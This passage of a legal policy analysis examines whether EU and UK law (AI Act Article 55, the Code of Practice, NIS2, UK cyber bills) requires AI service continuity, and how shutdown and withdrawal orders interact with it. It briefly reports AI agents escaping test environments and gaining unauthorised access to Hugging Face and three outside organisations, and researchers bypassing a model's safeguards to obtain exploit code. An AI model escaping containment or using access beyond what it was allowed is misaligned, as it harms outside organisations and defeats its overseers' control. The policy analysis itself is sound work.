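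A weakness of this argument is that the Commission might use reach only to decide borderline cases, in which a model is nearly as capable as the most capable ones. Recital 111 could support either reading, because it states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" but also accepts a significant impact due to reach as an alternative ground for classification. Even if reach counts, the harms that Röttger and colleagues attribute to it come from ordinary use, mainly through biased answers that gradually influence millions of people. They consider it implausible that reach alone could cause a catastrophe. That judgement seems sound for bias, but they did not study outages, so it doesn't settle whether an outage of a widely used model could cause one.

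Hacker and colleagues set out three possible meanings of "specific", and the answer for outages depends on which is correct.

Under the narrowest meaning, a risk would qualify only if less advanced models did not pose that category of risk at all. Outages would fail this test, as would cyberattacks and disinformation, since older models can assist with both. A definition that excluded cyberattacks and disinformation would leave few risks for the Act's systemic-risk duties to cover.

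Another interpretation concerns the level of risk. It allows for older models causing the same kind of harm, as long as the combination of probability and severity is significantly greater with the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that this interpretation prevails, partly because Article 3 defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

An outage might qualify on this basis, because customers give the most capable models work that other models cannot do, so losing one may cause more harm and leave fewer substitutes. If a bank uses a leading model to find and repair flaws in its software, an older model may be unable to take over. But the harm also depends on who relies on the model and how well prepared they are. Losing an old model in an emergency control room could be far worse than losing the newest one in a marketing department. A regulator would need evidence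 that capability itself makes outages more dangerous, but the public record of the September 2026 failures consists mainly of status logs and complaint counts.

On the widest reading, the risk need only relate to capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Text generation would qualify, and customers lose access to it during an outage. Hacker and colleagues would welcome a more open definition but reject this reading of the current one. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense if the phrase covered ordinary text generation. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

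Palumbo finds the definition more open in another respect, because its seemingly closed list of protected interests includes "society as a whole", a phrase so vague that it could cover almost any large-scale harm. This is a good argument for including unlisted harms such as unemployment. It adds little for outages, because health and safety are already on the list and the obstacle is the required link to capabilities.

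An outage in which a model simply stops is therefore probably not a systemic risk under the Act. A regulator that disagreed should rely on the level of risk and prove its case for particular uses of a particular model. The answer is different if the model's own capabilities cause the outage. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and disables it, the definition clearly covers the loss of service because it results from the model's ability to hack.

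Hacker and colleagues propose changing the Act to define systemic risk without reference to a model's rank, and then to state separately which providers have duties. In their own framework, systemic risk includes the failure of a single model on which many sectors depend, such as one used by both a hospital group and a bank. It also includes the simultaneous failure of several services with a common weakness, which resembles what may have happened to Claude and Grok in September. Hacker and colleagues mostly give examples of biased or faulty outputs, but their reasoning applies equally to outages.

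The change would also solve the "moving target problem". Under the present definition, a model can lose its systemic-risk status when newer models overtake it, even if its risks and uses stay the same. This is a serious defect for continuity because hospitals and utilities often keep using a tested version for years.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats.

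The duty to evaluate a model includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. Evaluation examines how a model behaves while it is running, so a provider could test every version thoroughly and still have its service go down every week without breaching the duty.

The duty to assess and mitigate has more potential. It covers risks at EU level from a model's development, placing on the market or use. If outages counted as systemic risks, the provider would have to consider their sources, which might include dependence on one cloud region. But Palumbo sees no indication that a provider must mitigate every risk it identifies. The provider has discretion over which risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. It might respond to outage risk by giving longer notice before it retires a model, or by reserving capacity for hospitals. The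 article sets no minimum availability or restoration time, so a provider could comply fully without guaranteeing either.

The duty to report incidents starts after the harm has occurred, so a provider that reports every serious incident on time meets it, however often its service stops.

The cybersecurity duty comes closest to covering availability. Cybersecurity ordinarily includes keeping systems running under attack, and the EU's Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include events that could disrupt a network. A provider with no defence against floods of hostile traffic would therefore struggle to show "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". But the duty doesn't cover most of the interruptions that customers have experienced. For example, the cloud fault that disrupted ChatGPT on 23 July 2026 began with routine maintenance. Good security also can't prevent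 a provider's insolvency or a government order. A provider could comply fully with the duty without promising anything about availability beyond reasonable resistance to attack.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is brief, so the practical detail is in a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that providers may sign.

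The European Union stated in recital 41 of its 2026 amending regulation that codes of this kind do not grant a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must assume a provider complies with the Act unless someone shows otherwise. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, write that signatories who follow the Code benefit from this presumption. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

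Signatories must assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

All four risks concern what a working model might do. The drafters chose this focus deliberately. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft and found that the drafters had revised the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could fully assess all four without considering what its customers would do if the model went offline.

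Measure 2.1 could still cover outages, because it requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A large outage has several of the characteristics that an appendix lists as contributing to a systemic risk, since its effects depend on reach, develop quickly and compound one another. The list also includes difficulty of reversal, which an outage usually lacks because engineers restore the service. But the appendix also treats specificity to high-impact capabilities as essential, so a provider that follows the Code must still address the hardest part of Article 3(65).

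A provider could reasonably consider outages under Measure 2.1, conclude that they are not specific to its model's capabilities, and do no more. It would have complied without offering any assurance of availability. The exercise might still be useful to a regulator, which could ask to see the reasoning. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, will give much attention to risks other than the four specified.

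The Code's security measures mainly stop people from stealing or tampering with a model. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they aim to reduce exploitable vulnerabilities, keep intruders out of networks, protect unreleased model parameters and guard against insiders. They might prevent an attacker from shutting a model down, but a provider could implement all of them without having a second data centre.

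Before placing the model on the market, signatories must also send the AI Office a report describing the model's characteristics and how the provider has assessed and mitigated systemic risks. The report need not mention outages if the provider has not identified them as a systemic risk.

### Reporting deadlines under the Code

The Act requires model providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for these reports. The law firm BCLP describes the two shortest, which cover critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

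| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that assesses AI companies, adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

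The two-day deadline probably excludes outages that engineers can reverse, as the deadline for high-risk systems does. ALLAI describes the trigger only as a serious disruption, but BCLP includes the word "irreversible", as the Act's definition does. A reversible outage might still fall under another deadline, for example if an attack caused it. The three chatbots that failed on 3 September 2026 were all working again within four hours, and nothing their makers disclosed suggests that any of the failures had to be reported.

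Reports on incidents that do qualify could be valuable. The Future of Life Institute notes that they must set out the timeline, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, which is the information customers lacked after the September failures. But Article 55(3) makes information obtained under the article subject to confidentiality rules, so a bank trying to find its shared points of failure may never see it.

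Signatories must also monitor outside sources, such as media reports and incident databases, and give users and companies that build on their models clear channels for reporting incidents. A hospital harmed by an outage could use such a channel to tell the provider about the harm. If the incident was reportable, the provider's time limit for reporting it would then start to run. The provider would still not have to restore the service by any particular time.

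### Fines and the first investigations

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose fines for breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and for failing to answer a formal request for information or answering it misleadingly. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which could itself interrupt a service.

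The Commission has not fined anyone under these powers so far. Its first known inquiries concern two incidents from the summer of 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays that report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

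As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic but had not confirmed a formal investigation, which is a later step. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies.

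The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that the incidents therefore fall outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this view, since it requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, but that duty applies only if the model legally counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission's position would be stronger if the agents ran on models already on sale, which the exclusion does not cover.

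The outcome will matter for safety testing but is unlikely to establish a duty of service continuity. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office's requests covered issues including security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. According to Constantin, the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission could have treated an outage as harm caused by a model's capabilities if the OpenAI agent had taken Hugging Face offline, but Article 55 would probably not have applied if a maintenance error had taken down OpenAI's own service for the same length of time.

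## Reconciling continuity with prohibitions and orders to stop a model

A continuity duty requires a company to keep a service running. A prohibition, or an order from a regulator, may require the same company to turn it off. Ranking the rules resolves most of these conflicts:

1. A prohibition in Article 5 of the AI Act comes first, because a legislature that bans a practice does not want anyone to carry it on reliably.
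2. Next comes an order to stop from an authority with the power to give one. The company must obey it unless a court suspends or annuls it.
3. The continuity duty applies to whatever the company may still lawfully run.
4. Promises of availability in a contract come last.

A national parliament cannot change this ranking, because the AI Act is an EU regulation, which overrides conflicting national law. A later EU regulation could change it, even by accident, so anyone drafting an EU continuity duty should write the ranking into the text.

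Orders from foreign governments do not fit the list. A US directive has no legal force in the EU, so it cannot override a European duty. But a US company will almost certainly obey it, and a European regulator has no practical means of turning the model back on. Forbidding the provider to obey would therefore put it in breach without restoring the service. A European duty should instead require providers and customers to prepare for such an order.

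### When only one function is illegal

Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and a breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 has no exception for services people depend on. But it bans particular practices, and one product can combine banned and lawful ones.

Suppose a hospital rents a platform with two functions. The first ranks patients arriving at the emergency department by urgency. The second uses ward cameras and headsets to analyse nurses' faces and voices, and alerts managers to nurses who seem anxious or frustrated. The triage function is lawful, and Annex III lists it as a high-risk use. Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

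Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the safety exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. The vendor might still argue that the monitoring serves safety because anxious nurses make more mistakes. It would have a better case for a tool that detected only tiredness, because recital 18 does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions.

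The hospital must therefore turn off the staff monitoring immediately, while any continuity duty for triage still applies. Whether it can do both depends on how the vendor built the platform. If the two functions are separate, triage can continue. If the platform uses the emotion scores to send the most urgent patients to the calmest nurses, the vendor has to remove the scores and check that the platform still works properly, and staff may have to sort patients by hand in the meantime. If the vendor cannot separate the functions, the hospital must stop using the whole platform, because patients' need for triage does not justify continuing the monitoring.

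A continuity duty is most useful before that point. It could require vendors of essential services to build functions that customers can switch off separately, and require hospitals to practise working without those functions.

### The EU's powers to stop a system or a model

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act apply without an order. For other dangers, Article 79 gives national authorities power over AI systems, and Article 93 gives the Commission power over general-purpose models. Both powers have been in force since 2 August 2026.

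| | Article 79 | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | National market surveillance authority | European Commission |
| Test | The system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and an evaluation finds a breach of the Act | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Procedure | Evaluation, then an order to correct, withdraw or recall the system; a provisional national ban if the company does not comply | Optional talks with the provider, then a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model; a possible fine for refusing |
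| Notice to the company | Normally at least 10 working days to respond, then at most 15 working days to act | Normally at least 10 working days to respond; no fixed time to act |
| Notice to customers | None required | None required |

The right to respond comes from Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which the AI Act extends to both powers. In an emergency, an authority can act before hearing the company, but it must then hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. It must also give its exact grounds. These are good safeguards, but they protect the company that receives the order, so a hospital that depends on the product might first learn of a recall when the service stops.

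Withdrawal prevents further supply of a system, while recall takes it out of service or disables it for customers who already have it. A hospital could keep using a withdrawn system installed on its own machines, but not a recalled one. The distinction is less clear for a hosted model, because the provider supplies it again with every request.

An Article 79 order can also be narrower than either, because the authority may accept any corrective action that ends the breach. It could order the triage vendor to remove only the staff monitoring. Until the high-risk requirements apply, most breaches an authority can find in infrastructure AI will concern Article 5 or the transparency rules. Article 82 will later let authorities act against high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

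Article 93 oddly sets a stricter test for requesting mitigation measures than for requesting withdrawal or recall. All of these requests must be "necessary and appropriate", but only mitigation also requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, should fill the gap. The Commission could not properly request a recall if a milder measure would work, and it would have to weigh the harm to people who depend on the model. That harm could be much wider than under Article 79, because every application built on the model would lose it. The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. It might, for example, offer to withdraw the model in stages, with hospitals last.

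### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commission has not yet used Article 93 to remove a model. The best evidence of such an order's effects comes from the United States, where the government used a different power and gave almost no notice.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that there were around 50 partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

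At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, in the United States or abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

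The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access. The same article describes ENISA as still negotiating for access a few days earlier, so ENISA may not have had access when the models were turned off. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

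Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so the obvious response was for customers to switch to one of them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models and reroute or disable it. It also advised them to check whether industry rules or promises to their own customers required a review before they switched. Little is public about how many companies switched or how well the substitutes worked.

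At least one customer, a legal AI start-up called Legion, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. A claim against Anthropic might have been harder. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, warns that most AI providers' contracts let them suspend a service to comply with regulation.

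Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as Anthropic told Fortune (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. SC Media UK reports that users then had to verify their nationality, but Anthropic's announcement mentions no such check.

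By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead. The filter is a much narrower way to stop a dangerous use than turning off the model, although Anthropic acknowledges that it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. Mishcon de Reya points out that this defence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own descriptions of how dangerous its new models were.

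The interruption lasted over eighteen days, roughly thirty times as long as the AWS outage of October 2025. The interruption is strong evidence that a government can remove a model without notice, but weaker evidence of how much harm a removal would do to essential services. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and a close substitute was still running. An order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would be a much harder test of service continuity.

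Governments can avoid the problem by acting before a model is released. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. Most customers had never used GPT-5.6, so they had nothing to replace.

### What British and European officials concluded

The European Commission objected mainly that the order discriminated between Americans and everyone else. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but argued that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also saw the episode as further proof that Europe needs technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, called for cooperation and described Europe as an economic opportunity,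 not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Brussels then had to negotiate for access with the White House rather than Anthropic.

In the House of Lords on 16 June, Baroness Kidron asked whether relying on US companies in health, education and security had made the UK vulnerable. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not answer directly, according to Computer Weekly. In the Hansard transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she pointed to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI and described sovereignty as leverage over key parts of the supply chain. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions rather than billions of pounds.

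Another peer drew almost the opposite lesson, that the UK's AI Security Institute should have a statutory power to delay or block dangerous models. The institute had reportedly found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models before their launch, and Anthropic had released the models anyway. Lloyd preferred to leave AI risks to each sector's regulators.

None of these officials proposed a duty on hospitals or model providers to prepare for the next withdrawal. A domestic model would protect British users from a US order but not from an order by their own government, which asked Parliament two months later for the power to give such orders.

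### Secret directions against suppliers

In August 2026, the UK government proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's cybersecurity rules for essential services. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior minister could issue "vendor-related directions" on national security grounds. These could require an organisation to stop buying from a supplier, restrict its use of that supplier's products, or disable equipment already installed. The power would cover data centres, digital infrastructure, energy, water, transport and health, and ministers could extend it to other providers of essential services. A minister could therefore order a hospital to stop using a particular company's AI even if the company wanted to keep supplying it.

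Ministers would normally have to consult both the organisation and the supplier, but could skip this on national security grounds. They would have to announce that they had issued a direction and name its recipient, but not necessarily the supplier. They could withhold details and forbid the recipient to discuss the direction. Parliament would get only an annual report giving the number of directions, the number changed or revoked, and the sectors affected.

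Lloyd argues that the power would let ministers act "before a threat materialises". This argument is persuasive for equipment from a hostile state, since an early order leaves more time to replace it. Britain did something similar when it removed the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks.

The secrecy is harder to defend on continuity grounds. Other hospitals using the same supplier would not know to prepare for a direction of their own. A hospital that received one might be unable to ask them which substitutes work, and would need written government approval to hire an outside specialist to help it comply. Ministers may need to hide the reasons for a direction, but they should at least let the recipient talk to the people who will carry out the switch.

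The amendments went forward for the Lords committee stage in September. The bill was still before Parliament in late October, when the government was adding further clauses on AI.

### Emergency shutdown of data centres and AI systems

Backbenchers had meanwhile sought a more drastic power through UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a new clause to the same bill tabled by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The clause would have let regulations give ministers a last-resort power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI was contributing to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

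The clause was unusually detailed about procedure. It would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and the minister to report to Parliament within seven days. Officials who closed premises or turned off systems to enforce the rules would have had to give written reasons, and the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation.

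But the exercises would only have tested whether a data centre could receive the order and shut down safely, not whether its customers could cope. Shutting down a whole site might cut off hospital records and payment systems that had nothing to do with the dangerous AI. The clause did not require the minister to weigh this risk, even though disruption of essential services was one of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. Turning off only the AI system would often be safer.

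The bill passed the Commons on 16 June without Sobel's clause. The same day, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a digital sovereignty strategy, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the Lords, calling shutdown powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Cabinet Office replied that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought a British switch would do little against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

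The Cabinet Office is right about models that run abroad, which include most of the leading ones. Its argument is weaker in the emergency Sobel described, in which an AI system running in a British data centre is helping to disrupt the power grid. Turning off that system could end the immediate harm, even if the model remained available elsewhere. The authority to order a shutdown would rarely be useful, but that doesn't justify having no procedure for when it is needed.

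A shutdown power is unlikely to become law because the government opposes it. The government also declined to back Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI, while exploring narrower security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October it sought information instead. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment, tabled on 19 October, for investigating how AI cyber incidents happen. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

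### Would a continuity duty keep dangerous models running?

Critics could argue that continuity duties make dangerous models harder to turn off. A company that faces a fine for every interruption may wait for more evidence before it stops a model. A regulator may hesitate because hospitals rely on the model, and the company can cite that reliance to argue against intervention.

Part of this reluctance comes from dependence on the model and would exist without a continuity duty. The US government had no duty to maintain anyone's service in June 2026, yet infrastructure providers were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. A regulator that cares about patients will consider how stopping a model would affect them, whatever the law requires.

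A tested fallback reduces the harm from turning a model off, so it should make the regulator more willing to order a shutdown. Suppose a regulator sees a one-in-fifty chance that a flawed model will help an attacker injure 1,000 people, which is an expected harm of 20 injuries. If turning off the model would cause 50 injuries in unprepared hospitals, the regulator has a reason to leave it on. If the hospitals have practised working without the model and turning it off would cause only 5 injuries, the regulator should turn it off. Real regulators will not have such precise numbers, but a tested fallback still strengthens the case for turning the model off.

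The reply is weaker if the fallback shares the flaw. In June, the natural substitute for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code, according to Anthropic's tests. If the government had applied its standard consistently, it would have had to restrict Opus 4.8 too. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was difficult to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. A fallback is safest when it uses a different model from a different company, or no AI at all. Having a fallback may also encourage hospitals to rely more on AI, so they need to retest the fallback as their use of AI grows.

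Even with the fallback, a company would still fear a fine for stopping a model, and that fear is justified if the law penalises every interruption. The duty should therefore excuse interruptions that the law or an authority requires, and those that a company makes in good faith to prevent serious harm. The law should still penalise a company that had no tested plan for stopping. Companies should also have to record their reasons at the time, so that they cannot later describe a botched update or a commercial decision as a safety measure.

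With those exceptions, the reply is stronger than the objection. It is still a prediction about how regulators and companies would behave, since no regulator has yet had to stop a model that hospitals had long depended on.

### How to write an order that limits disruption

An authority can write an order to stop a model so that stopping it does less harm. This option does not apply to a practice banned by Article 5, which has to stop immediately.

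1. **Narrow the scope.** The order should identify the dangerous function, the model version and the users it covers. The authority should prefer a restriction to a full withdrawal if a restriction would remove the danger. It should also ask whether the company can carry out the order as written, because the June directive covered only foreign nationals but ended up cutting off Americans too.

2. **Give notice where it is safe.** If the danger allows, the authority should give essential users enough time to switch before their tolerable outage runs out. If a public announcement would help attackers, it can warn hospitals and utilities in confidence. Some dangers leave no time for either, and users then have only the plans they made beforehand.

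3. **Check the fallback.** Before the model stops, the authority should find out what essential users will switch to, and whether the substitute has the same flaw or runs in the same data centre. If no safe substitute exists, it could let a few essential users continue under supervision while everyone else loses access. The US government did something similar with Mythos 5, but only after two weeks.

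4. **Set a date for review.** The order should give its reasons and explain what the company must do to have it lifted. For an urgent order, the authority should hear the company within days and then decide whether to keep, narrow or end the restriction. It should hear from hospitals and other essential users at the same review, since the company may not know what the interruption is doing to their patients.

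## Applying cyber and critical-infrastructure law to data centres, clouds and models

Cybersecurity law comes closer to a continuity duty than the AI Act does, because it treats availability as part of security. The EU's NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) requires data centre and cloud providers to plan for disruption and report long outages. It probably also applies to companies that sell access to a model over the internet. But it lets each company set its own recovery times. The UK is extending its older rules to data centres through a bill whose latest version also deals with AI agents.

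### Who NIS2 covers

NIS2 is a directive, so companies follow the national laws that put it into effect. Its first annex lists sectors such as energy, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, which includes cloud and data centre providers. In general, NIS2 covers an organisation in a listed sector if it has at least 50 staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million.

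A smaller company in a listed sector can also fall under NIS2, for example if its disruption could cause a "significant systemic risk". The phrase means here what it means to financial regulators. A firm of thirty people that supplies speech-to-text software to four hundred hospitals could therefore be covered if its product counts as a cloud service.

Large organisations in the first annex of NIS2 are "essential entities". Regulators can inspect them without first suspecting a breach, and member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Hospitals and utilities also have duties under NIS2, so the law covers both suppliers and their customers. Banks follow separate EU rules for finance.

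The rules are harder to apply to companies in the middle of the supply chain. Under recital 35, a data centre that a company runs only for its own purposes does not provide a "data centre service", so a model developer that owns its machines is covered, if at all, because of the service it sells. A cloud company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in a member state if it offers services in the EU. But a data centre operator in Memphis that serves only an American model developer offers no services in the EU, so it has no such duty, even if a hospital in Lyon depends on the developer's model.

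### Whether a hosted model is a cloud service

NIS2's annexes do not mention AI models, but a model sold through an API closely fits most elements of the directive's definition of a cloud computing service. Article 6(30) defines this as a digital service that enables on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources. Recital 33 explains each element.

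| Element | Meaning in recital 33 | Model sold through an API | Free chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand administration | Customers set up computing capacity themselves, without the provider's staff | Usually met: the customer opens an account, creates keys and chooses how much to use | Doubtful: the user only types questions |
| Broad remote access | Available over a network from many kinds of device | Met | Met |
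| Scalable and elastic | The provider allocates and releases resources as demand changes | Met, within usage limits | Met |
| Shareable | Many users share the equipment, but the provider processes each one's work separately | Met | Met |

The recital counts software and applications as computing resources and lists software sold as a service among the types of cloud. This makes it difficult for a developer to argue that its product is not a cloud service because customers buy answers rather than computing resources. Usage limits don't exclude the product either, since every large cloud has them.

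A better objection is that the definition would then include almost everything online. Search engines also run on elastic pools of shared machines, yet NIS2 lists them separately, which suggests that its drafters did not consider every such service a cloud. The phrase "on-demand administration" helps to distinguish cloud services from the rest. A software company that builds a triage tool on an API decides how much capacity to buy and which model version to run, and can often reserve machines. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe administers nothing. A business subscription is between the two, but closer to the API, because the customer's IT department can usually add users and set permissions through a console.

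A company that sells model access to businesses should assume that NIS2 covers it, though the case for covering a free chatbot is weaker. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download falls outside NIS2's definition of a cloud computing service because it provides no pool of computing resources. If a hospital reaches a model through a large cloud provider's catalogue, NIS2 clearly covers the cloud provider, whether or not it covers the developer.

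It is harder to tell which law applies to AI agents, because they may act on a customer's systems as well as answer requests. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* says the applicable law depends on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it. The firm expects both EU and UK law to require security measures for high-impact agents, mainly to address risks to users and outsiders. An agent that installs software and maintains a customer's servers might make its supplier a managed service provider, a category that NIS2 lists separately.

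### What a cloud or data centre must do to stay available

Article 21 of NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to network and information systems and to limit the effect of incidents on customers. Ten kinds of measure are compulsory, including business continuity, which covers backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. The article takes an all-hazards approach, so a company must prepare for power cuts, floods and its own mistakes as well as attacks. This goes well beyond the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the AI Act.

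For clouds, data centres and managed service providers, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 supplies the detail. It applies directly, without national legislation, but not to hospitals or utilities. A company must start with a business impact analysis, which works out what a severe disruption would do to its operations, and use this to set continuity requirements. Its recovery plan should then cover:

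- when to activate the plan and who is responsible;
- the order in which to restore operations, with recovery objectives for each;
- the backups, spare equipment and staff that recovery needs;
- how to return to normal from temporary arrangements.

Backups must be on a different network from the original system and far enough away to survive a disaster at the main site. The company must test its plans at set intervals and review them after significant incidents. Where the regulation requires something only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", a company that decides against it must record its reasons. That record is often a regulator's best evidence of how seriously the company took the risk.

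The AWS outage of October 2025 shows where these rules would help. A regulator could reasonably ask whether AWS had ever tested recovering EC2 after many leases lapsed at once, and whether it had revised its recovery plan since. Asking for more backup components would have been less useful, because two redundant components caused the failure.

The rules leave a large gap because they let each company set its own recovery objectives. A model provider may well comply if it sets a 24-hour target for restoring its API, bases the target on a careful impact analysis and meets it in every test, even though an emergency control room that uses the API can tolerate an outage of only five minutes. Article 21 requires the provider to consider how incidents affect its customers, so a regulator could challenge a target that ignored known emergency users. But a provider several contracts away from the control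 room may not know that it exists.

The supply-chain rules have a similar limit. Article 21 requires an organisation to manage the security of its relationships with its *direct* suppliers, which for a hospital means the company that sold it the letter-drafting tool. The hospital would be sensible to ask which model and cloud region the tool uses, but NIS2 does not clearly require it to trace the whole chain. The implementing regulation goes a little further for cloud providers. When they choose suppliers, they must consider, where applicable, their ability to diversify and avoid being locked in to one company. A model provider covered as a cloud provider would therefore have to consider its dependence on a single data centre, even one outside the EU.

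NIS2 also does little to address insolvency. It covers events that threaten systems and data, and a bankrupt provider's machines may still be working normally.

### What the Critical Entities Resilience Directive adds

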